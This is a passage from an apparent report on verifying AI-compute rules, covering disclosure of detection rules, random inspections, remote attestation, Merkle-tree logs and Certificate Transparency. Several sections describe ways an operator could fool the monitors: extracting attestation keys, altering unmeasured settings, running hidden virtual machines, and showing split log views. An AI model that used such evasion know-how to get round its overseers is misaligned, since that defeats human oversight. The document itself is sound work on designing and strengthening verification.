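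Publishing a detection rule makes behaviour easier to interpret, because people who know that no disguise will help have no reason to adopt one. The decision-maker therefore usually sees them as they are. If people have to guess the rule, they may disguise themselves even when it doesn't help, and a suspicious profile could then have come from any of *k*<sub>in</sub> original profiles.

The result concerns the worst case, so it doesn't mean that a regulator would make ten times as many mistakes in an ordinary year. It also rests on two assumptions that suit college admissions better than arms control. The first is that the decision-maker learns after each decision whether it was right, but a regulator may never hear about a violation it missed. The second is that some rule in the set classifies everyone perfectly even after they have adapted to it, and it is uncertain whether such a rule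 exists for monitoring AI chips.

All this work largely leaves out determined adversaries. Ghalme and colleagues cap what anyone will spend on manipulation and assume that the lender knows what each change costs. Leitner and Williams let the bank choose an asset but not interfere with the estimate, which is a single number. A government that wants a forbidden model may spend billions and search the published rule for gaps, and one gap may be enough. It can then use the same gap for every hidden run until the regulator finds out. These papers are therefore a better guide to how ordinary companies behave, since those companies want to stay out of trouble at a reasonable cost, than to how a hostile state would.

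### The Federal Reserve publishes its models

The Fed has now tried something close to the experiment that Tarullo warned against. It had never kept its tests entirely secret. In a September 2025 speech, Governor Michael Barr recalled that in the tests after the 2008 crisis, the Fed disclosed the recession scenario, the basic method and each bank's result (Federal Reserve, 2025). From 2019 it also described certain equations and showed how its models treated hypothetical loan portfolios. Banks still complained that they could fail without warning however well they prepared.

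In December 2024 the Fed announced that it would change its stress tests, and that month industry groups sued for more transparency and a say in the rules. *Fed Proposes Greater Transparency in Stress Testing Framework* reports that Michelle Bowman, the vice chair for supervision, later regretted that the Board had acted "only after a lawsuit became inevitable". On 24 October 2025 the Federal Reserve (2025) asked for public comment on its models, its framework for designing scenarios and the scenarios for the 2026 test. It released details of the models at the same time (*Enhanced Transparency and Public Accountability Proposals Q&As*, 2025).

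Barr voted against the proposals. In his *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability* (2025), he predicted that banks would move into assets whose risks the published models underestimated, and would buy temporary hedges that looked good on the day of the test. Banks might also neglect their own risk models and copy the Fed's, creating a "model monoculture" in which they all missed the same danger. He expected the consultation to push capital requirements down, because banks would object to whatever raised them and keep quiet about errors in their favour. He also argued that yearly comment rounds would slow changes to the models, and that if the Fed later decided disclosure had been a mistake, it could not undo it until the models had changed materially.

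Barr also said that under the Fed's new credit, market and operational risk models, banks would have appeared to have about $115 billion more capital in the 2024 or 2025 test. That increase came from the changes to the models, not from gaming. The Fed expected changes to its revenue model to offset most of it, but Barr doubted they would. He complained that the proposal acknowledged that gaming would increase without trying to estimate how much this would lower capital requirements.

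The banks argue that outsiders can correct errors and that a bank can plan its capital better when it knows how the Fed will calculate the requirement. A supervisor quoted by GARP (2026), a professional body for risk managers, said examiners can respond to gaming by watching for changes in a bank's portfolio and making sure that it holds enough capital for its real risks. To do this, examiners need a second source of information that the bank can't game in the same way. For a data centre, site visits or whistleblowers might provide one.

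In February 2026 the Federal Reserve (2026) kept banks' stress capital buffers, the part of their capital requirement that depends on the stress test, unchanged until 2027, when it could use models that took account of the comments. It still ran the 2026 test, mostly with the previous year's models, as its 2026 methodology document explains. Barr dissented again, saying in *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension* (2026) that the consultation was already causing the stagnation he had warned of, since it had frozen the buffers at "outdated levels". That June, banks' total capital fell by less in the test than in any year since a 2020 reform, as Campbell (2026) reported in *Banks ace stress test, but no capital changes at stake*, but the result didn't change their buffers.

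The Board adopted the final rules on 29 September 2026 by six votes to one, with Barr against, according to the Federal Reserve's voting record for 2026. The next day, the Federal Reserve announced (2026) that the changes would make the test more transparent and capital requirements less volatile. The Fed will now take comments on its scenarios every year, and on material changes to its models. It will also average each bank's results over two years from 2028, according to 鲍奕龙 (Bao Yilong) in *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革* (2026), an article on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn. The Fed expects this and the other changes to halve the yearly swings in requirements without materially changing their overall level.

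It's too early to say who was right about gaming. Banks have known the details of the models only since October 2025, and the Fed has not yet set buffers with the models it revised after consultation. The delay has already done some harm, because a year of fresh results had no effect on requirements. According to Bloomberg Law's *Fed's Barr Offers Alternative Reforms to Big-Bank Stress Test* (2025), Barr has suggested an alternative that would separate capital levels from the test results. If a published test no longer determines the penalty automatically, a bank gains less by gaming it. A similar approach could be useful in AI, where a regulator could treat a flag as the start of an inquiry and base any penalty on what the inquiry finds.

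### Publish the method and hide the draw

A regulator that inspects at random can publish its whole method and keep only the random selection secret, like the key in Kerckhoffs's principle. The same is true of re-running training segments.

Suppose an operator declares 1,000 workloads in a month and 10 of them break the rule. The regulator checks *n* different workloads, and a check always exposes a violation. The chance that it finds none is the number of ways to choose *n* workloads from the 990 lawful ones, divided by the number of ways to choose *n* from all 1,000:

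P(miss) = C(990, *n*) / C(1000, *n*)

With 50 checks, the regulator has about a 40 per cent chance of finding at least one violation. It needs 205 checks to raise that chance to 90 per cent. An operator who knows these numbers can reduce its chance of being caught only by committing fewer violations.

Committing fewer violations does greatly reduce an operator's chance of being caught. If only one workload in the 1,000 breaks the rule, 50 checks find it 5 per cent of the time, and a 90 per cent chance requires 900 checks. Random inspection is therefore better at catching repeated violations than a single one. Monthly rounds of 50 checks have a better than 99 per cent chance of catching an operator that commits 10 violations every month for a year. But a violator might want only one forbidden training run. The regulator can partly address this by checking every very large workload and sampling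 the rest, and it can announce that policy too.

Imperfect checks further lower the chance of finding a violation. If an inspector recognises only 80 per cent of the violations they check, 50 checks will find at least one of the ten violations about a third of the time.

The less likely detection is, the larger the penalty must be to deter violations. At a 40 per cent chance of detection, a fine deters the ten violations only if it is more than two and a half times what the operator gains from them. Where the law allows only small fines, secrecy can be the wrong choice. Leitner and Williams describe work by Edward Lazear (2006), who found that if people don't respond much to penalties, an inspector who can watch only a few activities may do better by announcing which ones. Suppose a fine is worth five times the gain from a violation and the regulator can inspect one site in ten. If it chooses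 secretly, the expected fine is half the gain, so every site has reason to cheat. If it names the sites in advance, only those sites comply, but that is better than no compliance.

### Showing that the draw was fair

A secret draw creates a suspicion of its own. The regulator might spare a favoured company or keep drawing until it gets the workloads it wants to see, perhaps because they contain trade secrets. Commitments and public randomness can rule this out. The randomness could come from a national lottery or from a beacon, a service that publishes a new random number at fixed times. The procedure might run as follows:

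1. The operator numbers its workloads and publishes a commitment to the list and the records behind it.
2. The regulator picks a long random number, *r*, and publishes a commitment to it.
3. At a time that both sides agreed beforehand, the beacon publishes its number, *b*.
4. For each workload *i*, the regulator computes the hash H(*r*, *b*, *i*). It inspects the 50 workloads with the lowest results.
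5. After the inspections, the regulator reveals *r*. Anyone can check it against the commitment, recompute the 50 numbers and compare them with the workloads that the inspectors visited.

The operator can't predict the draw because it doesn't know *r*, and it can't rewrite its records afterwards because it has committed to them. The regulator can't influence the draw because it fixed *r* before anyone knew *b*. The public needs to see only the workload numbers, so the operator's customers and code can stay private.

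The regulator can leave out *r* and use the beacon alone when surprise doesn't matter, as with stored records. An operator that has committed to its records gains little from knowing which ones the inspectors will read. Site visits do need surprise, because a day's warning might be enough to move equipment.

The regulator must choose *r* before seeing *b*, because otherwise it could try thousands of values until the draw spared its friends. It could also claim to have lost *r* when it disliked the result, so the rules should require it to publish the failure and draw again under supervision. Even a perfect draw doesn't prove that the regulator kept *r* from friendly operators beforehand or that the inspectors did their work well.

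### Delayed publication and rotating tests

Some information needs to stay secret only until the people being checked have acted. For example, under a 2025 proposal for its bank stress tests, the Fed would publish draft scenarios by 15 October, according to a summary by the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell (2025). In a staff memo, the Federal Reserve (2025) moved the date of the balance sheets used in the test from 31 December to 30 September to make room for public comment. Banks would therefore see the draft scenarios only after that date, when they could still comment on them but could no longer rearrange the positions being tested to suit them. The delay protects only the scenarios, because banks would still know the models.

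An AI regulator that commits to its detection margin in January and reveals it in December is also delaying disclosure. People who can't see the current rule respond to old ones, as in the model that Shao and colleagues use. If the margin has to stay near 5 per cent because the meters are no more accurate than that, the first disclosure reveals most of what later ones would. Delay is most useful when next year's rule will differ in ways that nobody can work out from this year's.

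Rotating tests meet that condition better. The regulator keeps a stock of secret tests, uses some each year, and publishes them when it retires them. Outsiders can then judge whether the old tests were fair and sensible, while an operator that prepared only for those has no advantage on new ones. If the regulator also commits to the whole stock at the start, it can't later invent a test to trap a particular company. The main difficulty is writing new tests, which must be as hard as the old ones and different enough that practice on the old ones doesn't help.

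A regulator that lacks the resources for this might publish all of its tests and keep only the selection secret. Suppose it has 20 tests and runs 5 of them at random, and a violator has found a disguise that defeats 16. The violator escapes if all 5 come from those 16, which happens about 28 per cent of the time. Running all 20 would catch the violator. The regulator should therefore run every test if it has enough inspectors and computing time, and rely on a secret selection only if it doesn't. To catch a disguise that defeats all 20, it needs a test that the violator hasn't seen.

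## What does publishing a monitor's code prove?

A regulator that publishes its method still has to show that its machines follow that method. Suppose the data centre's monitoring program is published online and this month's report is "compliant". Five things must be true before an outsider should believe the report, and publishing the code directly helps to establish only the first.

| What has to be true | What can show it | What can still go wrong |
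|---|---|---|
| The source code does what the regulator claims | Outside review; mathematical proofs about the program | Reviewers miss a subtle fault |
| The installed program matches the source | A reproducible build | Everyone uses the same corrupt compiler |
| The computer is running that program | Remote attestation | Someone extracts the chip's key, or a setting escapes measurement |
| The inputs are real | Signed readings, seals, site visits | An honest meter measures the wrong cable |
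| No work bypasses the monitor | Chip counts, power and network measurements | The operator hides a small share of the work |

If any of the five conditions fails, the report is worthless. An outsider who is 95 per cent sure of each condition should be only about 77 per cent sure that all five hold, assuming the risks are independent.

### Reading the source and rebuilding the program

Kroll and colleagues point out that even experts often struggle to predict what a program will do by reading its source code. Programmers hold a contest to write misbehaving code that looks innocent to other programmers, and back doors in Juniper's network security products went unnoticed for years despite expert review. Automated review is also limited in theory, since Rice's theorem implies that no algorithm can decide, for every possible program, whether it has a given property of behaviour.

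The theorem is about programs in general, so a designer can avoid the problem by writing a small one that is easy to analyse. The designer can even supply a computer-checkable mathematical proof that the monitor flags every discrepancy above the margin. Aircraft makers already use such proofs, but producing them is expensive. If the monitor relies on a trained classifier, the source code shows how the developers trained it but not what it learned, so reviewers need to test the classifier itself.

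A compiler turns source code into a binary, the file of machine instructions that a computer runs, so an operator could publish the source of one program and install another. If the installed program and a new build of the published source have different hashes, that doesn't prove a swap, because compilers often add details that vary between builds, such as the time or a folder name. To make a build reproducible, the developers remove these variations and fix the exact version of the compiler and every component. Anyone can then compile the published source and check that the result has the same hash as the installed program.

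Few projects have fully reproducible builds, according to *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (Gloria Z, 2026), a guide written during a fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). A common substitute is a trusted builder, such as GitHub's automated build service, which compiles the program and signs a statement of which source code it used. Outsiders then have to trust the builder. Reproducible builds can also fail, because a corrupt compiler that everyone shares will give everyone the same corrupt program.

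### Remote attestation step by step

A reproducible build tells outsiders which program should be running. To find out which one a distant computer has actually loaded, they can use remote attestation:

1. **Measurement.** As the computer starts, each piece of software hashes the next before handing over control. The chip combines the hashes in a protected register. If the register holds *M*ᵢ₋₁ and the next component is *c*ᵢ, the new value is *M*ᵢ = H(*M*ᵢ₋₁, H(*c*ᵢ)). Software can add to the register but can't set it to a value of its choice, so the final number depends on every component and on their order.
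2. **Chip key.** The manufacturer gives each chip a unique secret key, which certifies a second key for signing attestations. A chain of certificates links this attestation key to the manufacturer.
3. **Signed quote.** The verifier sends a fresh random number. The chip replies with a quote, a signed statement that contains the measurement, the version of its built-in software and the random number. The random number prevents the operator from sending an old quote.
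4. **Comparison.** The verifier checks the signature and the certificates, and makes sure that the chip's software has no known faults. It then compares the measurement with the one that the published program should produce.

Attestation is riskier than secure boot, an older feature that makes a device refuse software without its manufacturer's signature. *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability Standards in the Age of AI* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2025) explains that secure boot needs only a public key on the device, so there is no secret to steal. Attestation needs a private key inside the chip, and anyone who extracts it can forge quotes.

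A genuine quote can also mislead if the measurement leaves something out. Gloria Z thinks this may be the most likely failure. Trail of Bits, a security firm, stressed the problem in its audit of WhatsApp's private AI service, because settings outside the main program can change what the program does. Suppose the data centre's 5 per cent margin is stored in a settings file that the chip doesn't measure. The operator could change it to 50 per cent and the quote would still match. The regulator can prevent this by having the chip measure the file too. Adding a long random number to the file, as in a commitment, keeps the measurement from revealing the margin.

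The measurement also describes the computer only as it was at start-up. An intruder who later takes over the operating system may be able to replace files while the monitor is running. *AI's hidden attack surface* (Osborne, 2026) reports that University of Toronto researchers cut a model's accuracy from 80 per cent to 0.1 per cent by changing a single bit in a graphics chip's memory. A hash taken at start-up wouldn't reveal such a change.

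### Who vouches for the chip?

Attestation lets the public check which program is running without trusting the operator, but the public still has to trust the chip's manufacturer to have designed the protected area correctly, kept the chip's key secret and certified only genuine chips. Gloria Z notes that anyone who can certify keys could, in principle, produce a valid quote for any program without a chip.

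A handful of companies, such as Intel, AMD and Nvidia, hold this power. A bank may be content to trust one of them, but a government might not trust a company based in a rival country. One remedy is to require quotes from chips by two independent manufacturers, so that a forger would have to compromise both. Another is to use open designs for the security parts of the chip, such as those from the OpenTitan and Caliptra projects. Some commercial products already include open designs. Outsiders can study the design, but they can't easily tell whether the factory followed it.

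### When the prover owns the machine

In 2025 several academic teams defeated leading trusted execution environments after gaining physical access to the servers. Intel (2025) acknowledged that attackers could use two of these attacks, WireTap and Battering RAM, to obtain attestation keys. Both worked on servers with an older type of memory. In October a third attack, TEE.fail, worked on newer Intel and AMD systems. Its equipment cost less than $1,000, according to SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys From Intel and AMD*. The stolen keys also undermined attestation for Nvidia's AI chips, because that attestation relies on the processors beside them.

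The vendors replied that they had never promised their products would resist such attacks. AMD said in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it planned no mitigations because physical attacks were out of scope. Intel took the same position on scope in *TEE.fail* (2025). Intel had responded to the two earlier findings by pointing to a feature of newer processors that gives some extra protection against one of them, but it didn't plan to list either in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities. It advised customers to "understand the physical protection properties of the platforms they are trusting".

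That advice is reasonable for someone renting a server from a cloud company, which locks its buildings and would lose business if its staff tampered with the machines. But an AI developer under investigation may own both the server and the building. If it extracts an attestation key, it can sign a quote for the published monitor while the computer runs something else. Every check in the fourth step will still pass, so the public will have no way of noticing.

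So attestation alone is weak evidence when a determined prover owns the hardware. It is more useful against an employee who can change software but can't tamper with the server unobserved, or a company that would cut corners but wouldn't attack its own chips. For stronger assurance, inspectors could record each chip's identity, seal the servers and accept quotes only from those chips. They would need control of the servers from delivery, since a key the operator extracted before their first visit would still work afterwards.

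### False inputs and hidden work

An attested program will process whatever data it receives. Signatures like those Simmons proposed for seismometers can stop the operator from altering a reading on its way from the meter, but a meter attached to the wrong cable will still sign accurate readings of that cable. An inspector therefore has to check where the cables go. The regulator can also compare the meter readings with a source that the operator doesn't control, such as the electricity company's records.

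Hidden work is harder to rule out. Cloud servers usually run several virtual machines, which are software imitations of separate computers, and each attestation covers only one of them. Gloria Z describes how an operator could run an approved, fully monitored virtual machine and start a second, unmonitored one on the same server. The first would still produce valid quotes. She regards this as the main gap between the private AI services that companies sell today and a system that could verify a treaty.

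She roughly calculates how much this could matter. In a data centre with 10,000 chips that each perform 10¹⁵ operations per second, 1 per cent of capacity is 10¹⁷ operations per second. At that rate, hidden computation would reach 10²⁴ operations, the strict limit in a treaty proposed by MIRI, in about 100 days. Reaching the 10²⁶ limit in the data-centre example would take about 32 years, but a site with 100,000 chips that hid 5 per cent of its capacity would reach that limit in less than eight months. Whether attestation leaves a dangerous gap therefore depends heavily on the legal limit and the size of the site.

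Power and network measurements can reveal some hidden work. The verifier can also re-run a sample of declared work, or send a chip a surprise question that it can answer quickly only if the declared model is already in its memory. Gloria Z thinks these methods together might give a good enough account of a data centre, but she lists this among the problems with no settled design.

### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

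Private Cloud Compute is an Apple service that handles requests too demanding for the AI model on an iPhone or Mac. Apple promises that the service uses personal data only to answer the request and doesn't store it, and that outsiders can verify both claims. The service isn't a monitoring system, but its users, like the public in the data-centre example, want to know what a program is doing on a computer they can't see. The device therefore checks a server's attestation, and Apple lists the service's software releases in a transparency log.

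Apple opened Private Cloud Compute to researchers in October 2024. Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* describes a security guide, the binaries for each release and the source code of some key components, which researchers may study under a limited licence. With a virtual research environment on a recent Mac, they can start the server software, send requests to demonstration models, and modify the software to see how it behaves. Apple also offers rewards of up to $1 million for serious flaws, including up to $100,000 for a way to run unattested code.

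Most of the source code for Apple's Private Cloud Compute is still closed. Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues (2026) report in *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute* that outsiders can't reproduce the builds and that Apple has removed the labels that would make the binaries easier to read. Outsiders also have no public interface for sending their own questions to the production model. Publishing the binaries partly makes up for the closed source, because researchers can examine the program that the servers attest to running without having to match it to source code. But working out what a program does takes much longer from machine instructions than from source code.

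Dittmar and colleagues did this for the software on Apple's devices and confirmed that it uses the published protocol. They then tested the servers by altering the digital tokens that authorise requests. A long-lived token shows that a device may use the service, and a one-time token accompanies each request. The published server code checks the long-lived token's signature, but the servers accepted tokens with invalid signatures, so the researchers concluded that the check was apparently switched off. They also found that some one-time tokens worked two to five times, and that the servers accepted a pair of tokens from different devices, although Apple's documentation said they would check for this.

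None of this let the researchers read other people's requests, and an attacker would still need a valid one-time token. Their tests also found no sign that the model's answers depended on earlier requests, which is consistent with Apple's privacy promise. But a reviewer who read only the source code would have reported that the servers check the signature, and someone had to test the live service to learn that they did not.

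Apple made the chips, wrote the software and ran the data centres for the original Private Cloud Compute service, so users had to trust Apple at almost every stage. In June 2026, Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* announced that some requests would go to Google Cloud, on servers with Intel processors, Nvidia AI chips and a Google security chip. Researchers with physical access to the hardware had broken the Intel technology in 2025, so the servers' other protections matter. Apple says that for components that could leak user data, attestation depends on at least two independent manufacturers. It also keeps an append-only ledger of the hardware, so that a substituted server should be noticeable.

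The company promised to publish all the binaries for the new servers and give researchers access to live servers in a research mode. It planned to phase in the full protections during a summer preview. Apple devices now ask for permission before AI features send data to Google Cloud, according to 9to5Mac's *Apple adds new popup for AI features that send data to Google*.

Google's Private AI Compute and Meta's Private Processing, which WhatsApp uses, follow a similar pattern. Gloria Z hopes regulators can build on such services because customer demand for them already gives companies a commercial reason to make their systems easier to check. But she accepts that a company gains little by defending its service against a hostile state, which is the case that matters most for a treaty.

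### The Swiss Post voting system

In February 2019 Swiss Post published the source code of a new version of an online voting system made by the Spanish company Scytl. Swiss law required public review before a system could serve more than a certain share of voters. The new version was meant to let outsiders verify an election without learning how anyone had voted. Its servers shuffled and decrypted the encrypted votes, and produced mathematical proofs that they had done both correctly.

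Sarah Jamie Lewis, Olivier Pereira and Vanessa Teague soon found that the proofs could pass even if someone had changed the votes. Their paper *Ceci n’est pas une preuve* describes the first flaw, which concerned the shuffle. The shuffle proof used commitments, which bind a party only if nobody knows a mathematical shortcut for opening them differently. The system let an authority generate the numbers behind these commitments without showing that it had no such shortcut. An authority with one could replace votes and still produce a proof that passed.

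The second flaw was in the proof of decryption. In the original form of such a proof, the verifier sends the prover a random challenge. To let anyone check the proof later, designers replace the challenge with a hash:

*c* = H(statement, prover's first message)

The hash has to cover the whole statement so that the prover can't adjust any of it after seeing the challenge. The Swiss program left part of the statement out of the hash, so a dishonest server could "prove" that a valid vote had decrypted to nonsense, and nobody would count that vote. *How not to prove your election outcome* (Haines, Lewis and colleagues) notes that the system's official security analysis described a different proof, which appeared to be correct. Someone who reviewed only that analysis would have approved a method that the program didn't use.

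A third flaw affected the codes voters used to check that the system had recorded their choice. Malicious software on a voter's computer could submit a meaningless vote and still obtain the code the voter expected.

Swiss Post and Scytl confirmed the first finding, and Swiss Post suspended the system after the third. No version of the system ran in the May 2019 referendum or the federal elections that October. One of the flaws was also in the earlier version, which four cantons had used since 2016, and another was in a system used for a state election in New South Wales. Other countries also used Scytl's software but didn't publish their code, so Haines and colleagues couldn't tell whether those systems had the same flaws.

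To get the 2019 code from Swiss Post, reviewers had to agree not to publish a vulnerability until at least 45 days after their last contact with the owners about it. The researchers instead used copies circulating online, then agreed a timetable for publication with the authorities. Swiss Post took over development in 2020 and later published the new system's code openly. Rules that took effect in 2022 require publication of the code and rewards for people who report faults. Three cantons resumed online voting in 2023.

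Reviewers found further problems before then. In *A privacy attack on the SwissPost e-voting system*, Cortier, Debant and Gaudry showed that dishonest authorities could learn, without being detected, how particular people had voted. In *Report on the Swiss Post e-Voting System*, Haines, Pereira and Teague (2022) praised the clearer documentation, which had exposed many problems already present in earlier versions, but they found that the review was still raising more questions than it settled.

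The Swiss case is strong evidence that outsiders can find serious faults that a system's makers and official reviewers have missed, but it doesn't show that publication will attract enough reviewers. The mathematics was so specialised that some of the same people examined both the old system and its replacement. They also had unusual advantages, including a law that let anyone study the code and publish the results. Haines and colleagues argue that without such a law, only people who want to exploit faults quietly have an incentive to find them.

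An AI regulator should worry about those people more than Swiss Post did, since every monitored company has a reason to study the code. It can reduce the risk by publishing the code well before the monitor goes into use, paying for reports of faults and leaving time to repair them. The Swiss followed roughly this order in 2019, when they released the new version before anyone had voted with it.

### Is publication necessary?

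Kroll and colleagues argue that publishing source code is often neither necessary nor sufficient for holding an automated system to account. It is insufficient for the reasons above, and because some systems change so quickly that the published code is out of date before anyone has studied it. Source code also can't show whether a random process was run fairly. For example, reading the program for the US State Department's immigration visa lottery wouldn't show whether officials had run it once or repeated it until their favourites won.

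Some researchers argue that publication is unnecessary because cryptography can prove the important facts without it. An agency can commit to a secret rule in advance, apply it, and then use a zero-knowledge proof to show that each decision followed from that rule. The agency has to design its system for this from the beginning, since adding such proofs later is much harder. They accept that the method can't show that the rule is a good one.

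Scytl's Swiss voting system had commitments and zero-knowledge proofs, and its operators could have pointed to proofs that passed every check. But mistakes in the specification and the code made the proofs unreliable, and outsiders found those mistakes only because they could read both. If a regulator asks the public to accept a proof in place of an open system, the software that produces and checks the proof still has to be open.

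This reply doesn't defeat the whole argument. Kroll and colleagues mainly want to protect decision rules and personal data, and neither has to be public for outsiders to examine the proof software. In the data centre example, the regulator could keep its 5 per cent margin secret and publish the program that proves the same margin was used for every operator. The claim that outsiders wouldn't understand the code is a weaker reason for hiding it. Kroll himself later argued in *The fallacy of inscrutability* (2018) that algorithms are fundamentally understandable.

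## How can a log show that nobody has rewritten it?

The data centre's operator could run exactly the published monitor and still edit the monitor's log afterwards. Suppose the monitor raises a flag in March, and by June the operator wants to remove it. A hash of the whole log taken in March would show only that the file has changed. The file changes even if nobody tampers with it, because the monitor adds entries every minute, so the hash can't distinguish a new entry from an altered old one.

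### Linking each entry to the one before

A hash chain deals with this by including the previous hash in each new one. A chain over three entries might look like this:

| Entry | Content | Hash stored with it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 09:00: declared run A starts | *h*₁ = H(entry 1) |
| 2 | 10:00: flag, 7 per cent of computation unexplained | *h*₂ = H(*h*₁, entry 2) |
| 3 | 11:00: monitor software updated | *h*₃ = H(*h*₂, entry 3) |

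If the operator changes "7 per cent" to "3 per cent", entry 2 no longer produces *h*₂. The operator can replace *h*₂, but then entry 3 no longer produces *h*₃. If it replaces *h*₃ as well, the chain is consistent again. So a forgery is detectable only if someone else kept a copy of a later hash. An auditor who wrote down *h*₃ at 11:00 can detect a change to any of the three entries.

In *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) tested a chain on simulated logs of AI agents, which are programs that carry out long tasks by operating other software. They edited an entry at each of ten positions in a log of 10,000 entries, and checking the chain alone caught nine of the edits. It missed the edit to the final entry because no later entry could reveal it.

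Long chains are also slow to check. A verifier who holds only the last hash of a billion-entry chain has to recompute almost a billion hashes to confirm that entry 2 belongs to it.

### Merkle trees

A Merkle tree makes this check much faster by hashing each entry, then hashing those hashes in pairs, and repeating the pairing until one hash, the root, remains. In a log with four entries whose hashes are A, B, C and D, the next level is P = H(A, B) and Q = H(C, D), and the root is R₄ = H(P, Q). The technical standard *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, 2021) also adds one prefix to entries and another to branches before hashing them, so that nobody can pass off a branch as an entry.

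To prove that entry 2 is in the log, the operator supplies A and Q, which together form an inclusion proof. The verifier hashes entry 2 to get B, computes P from A and B, computes the root from P and Q, and checks that it matches the root they already hold. The proof contains two hashes for a log of four entries, and each doubling of the log adds one more. For a billion entries, it contains about 30 hashes, or 960 bytes at 32 bytes each.

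A second kind of proof, called a consistency proof, shows that a newer log extends an older one. Suppose two more entries arrive, with hashes E and F, and let S = H(E, F). The new root is R₆ = H(R₄, S). An auditor who kept the old root R₄ needs only S to recompute the new one. If the result matches the log's new root, the first four entries are unchanged, because altering any of them would have altered R₄. Most consistency proofs need more than one hash, but a log of a billion entries never needs more than 31.

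The operator regularly signs the current root together with the number of entries, so it cannot later deny that it published that root.

### Two versions of the same log

An operator can still keep two logs, showing one with the March flag to an auditor who was in the building at the time and one without it to the public. Both pass every check above, because each log includes all its own entries and each new root extends the last. Laurie and colleagues accept that their standard doesn't prevent this and that users therefore have to trust each log.

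The two audiences can expose the operator by comparing roots. Two different signed roots for the same number of entries are proof of misconduct that anyone can check. In practice the audiences may never be in contact, so engineers use witnesses. Valsorda explains in *Building a Transparent Keyserver* that a witness stores the latest root it has seen from a log. When the operator produces a new root, the witness requests a consistency proof and signs the root only if the proof is valid. Users then reject any root without enough witness signatures. A witness takes few resources to run because it stores only one root for each log.

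The number of signatures required determines how many dishonest witnesses the system can tolerate. Valsorda's server, which lets people look up each other's encryption keys, requires two of three. Any two pairs of those witnesses share a member, so a single dishonest witness that signs two conflicting versions of the log could be enough to deceive users. If everyone required eight of ten, any two groups would share at least six witnesses, and the operator would have to corrupt all six. But the log would stop whenever three witnesses were offline. Valsorda describes a compromise with ten witnesses, in which users require three signatures and the people who monitor the log regularly see eight. Any group of three shares at least one witness with any group of eight.

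Witnesses help only if they are independent. Transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?* describes 15 devices that custodians were running, but counts them as one source of trust because a single team at Google was responsible for them all. Treaty partners could avoid this problem by having each state run its own witness. This would reveal little, because a witness receives the size of the log and some hashes but not the entries, so it also can't be used to check whether the entries are true.

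### Certificate Transparency

The largest test of these ideas is on the web. When someone visits their bank's website, the browser checks a certificate, which is a signed statement that a particular encryption key belongs to that site. Browsers trust many companies, called certificate authorities, to sign these statements. In July 2011 an attacker broke into one of these companies, DigiNotar in the Netherlands, and issued more than 500 fake certificates. According to Certificate Transparency's *Our Story*, attackers used the certificates to intercept traffic from Iran.

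Under Certificate Transparency, certificate authorities submit each certificate to public logs and receive signed receipts promising to add it, conventionally within 24 hours. Browsers refuse certificates without these receipts, and usually require them from at least two logs. *SoK* (2023), a survey of such systems, explains that requiring several logs makes it harder for a dishonest authority to conspire with a log's operator.

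Google started the first log in March 2013, but its Chrome browser didn't require logging for all new certificates until those issued after April 2018. Apple followed that October, and Firefox began requiring logging on desktop computers in February 2025 (Keeler, 2025, *Certificate Transparency is now enforced in Firefox on desktop platforms*). Some authorities let customers opt out of logging until this year. DigiCert, a large authority, ended that option on 1 June 2026 because Chrome's policy now obliges authorities to log every certificate. The browsers had unusual power because an authority would struggle to sell certificates that don't work in Chrome. An AI regulator would need similar leverage, such as refusing any compliance report that isn't in the log.

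In 2017 the logs showed that Symantec had wrongly issued thousands of certificates and that WoSign, a Chinese certificate authority, had backdated some of its own. Browsers and operating systems eventually stopped trusting certificates from both companies.

Somebody still has to check the log's entries. Between February 2024 and August 2025 Fina, a Croatian authority, issued twelve unauthorised certificates for 1.1.1.1, an address where the internet company Cloudflare runs a widely used service. All twelve were in public logs, but Cloudflare, which runs logs and sells a monitoring service, learned of them only in September 2025, from outsiders. Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) admits that the company's system didn't send alerts for certificates issued to numerical addresses, and that the company received too many alerts to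 review by hand. Cloudflare found no evidence that anyone had misused the certificates. It also called the discovery lucky, because most software that connects to this service doesn't require certificates to be logged.

This problem would be harder for an AI compliance log. A website's owner knows which certificates they requested, so they can recognise a false one. A data centre's customers could similarly check that the log describes their own workloads correctly, but nobody outside the operator would know to look for a secret training run.

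### How the logs themselves failed

Andrew Ayer, who runs a certificate monitoring service, counted 23 log failures from 2016 to 2025, 16 of them fatal. Ayer's *Learning from Certificate Transparency Log Failures* attributes most of them to poor software design. Six logs issued receipts for certificates they never added, and four published inconsistent roots. Only one failure came from a security breach.

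In 2016 Izenpe, a Spanish authority, accidentally created a split view by using its log's signing key on a test system, and it lost its status as a log operator. Another log, Yeti 2022, failed in 2021 because one bit flipped in the hash of entry 65,562,066, perhaps from a cosmic ray. The operator had already signed a root containing the wrong hash, so it couldn't repair the log without contradicting that root. Ayer (2021) points out in *How Certificate Transparency Logs Fail and Why It's OK* that websites kept working because their certificates also carried receipts from other logs.

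The Yeti case is a warning for AI regulators because a log designed to expose tampering also preserves accidental errors permanently. A monitoring system would need at least two logs, and the law would need to distinguish hardware faults from forgery. Otherwise, an operator could be punished for an error caused by a cosmic ray, or could delete a flag and claim that a cosmic ray was responsible.

Scale has been a problem too. Let's Encrypt, a nonprofit authority, now issues more certificates in a day than existed in total in 2013. Aas (2025) put the cloud costs of Let's Encrypt's logs at nearly seven figures a year in *End of Life Plan for RFC 6962 Certificate Transparency Logs*. Blevins (2025) reported in *DigiCert working to address log issues* that an overloaded database left one of DigiCert's logs with missing entries in March 2025. Operators have been moving to a design that stores the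 tree as ordinary files and issues a receipt only after adding the certificate. Valsorda (2026) reported in *Tuscolo2026h2 write-path degradation on August 9th* that one such log slowed badly for half an hour in August 2026 and rejected most submissions, but lost none of those it had accepted.

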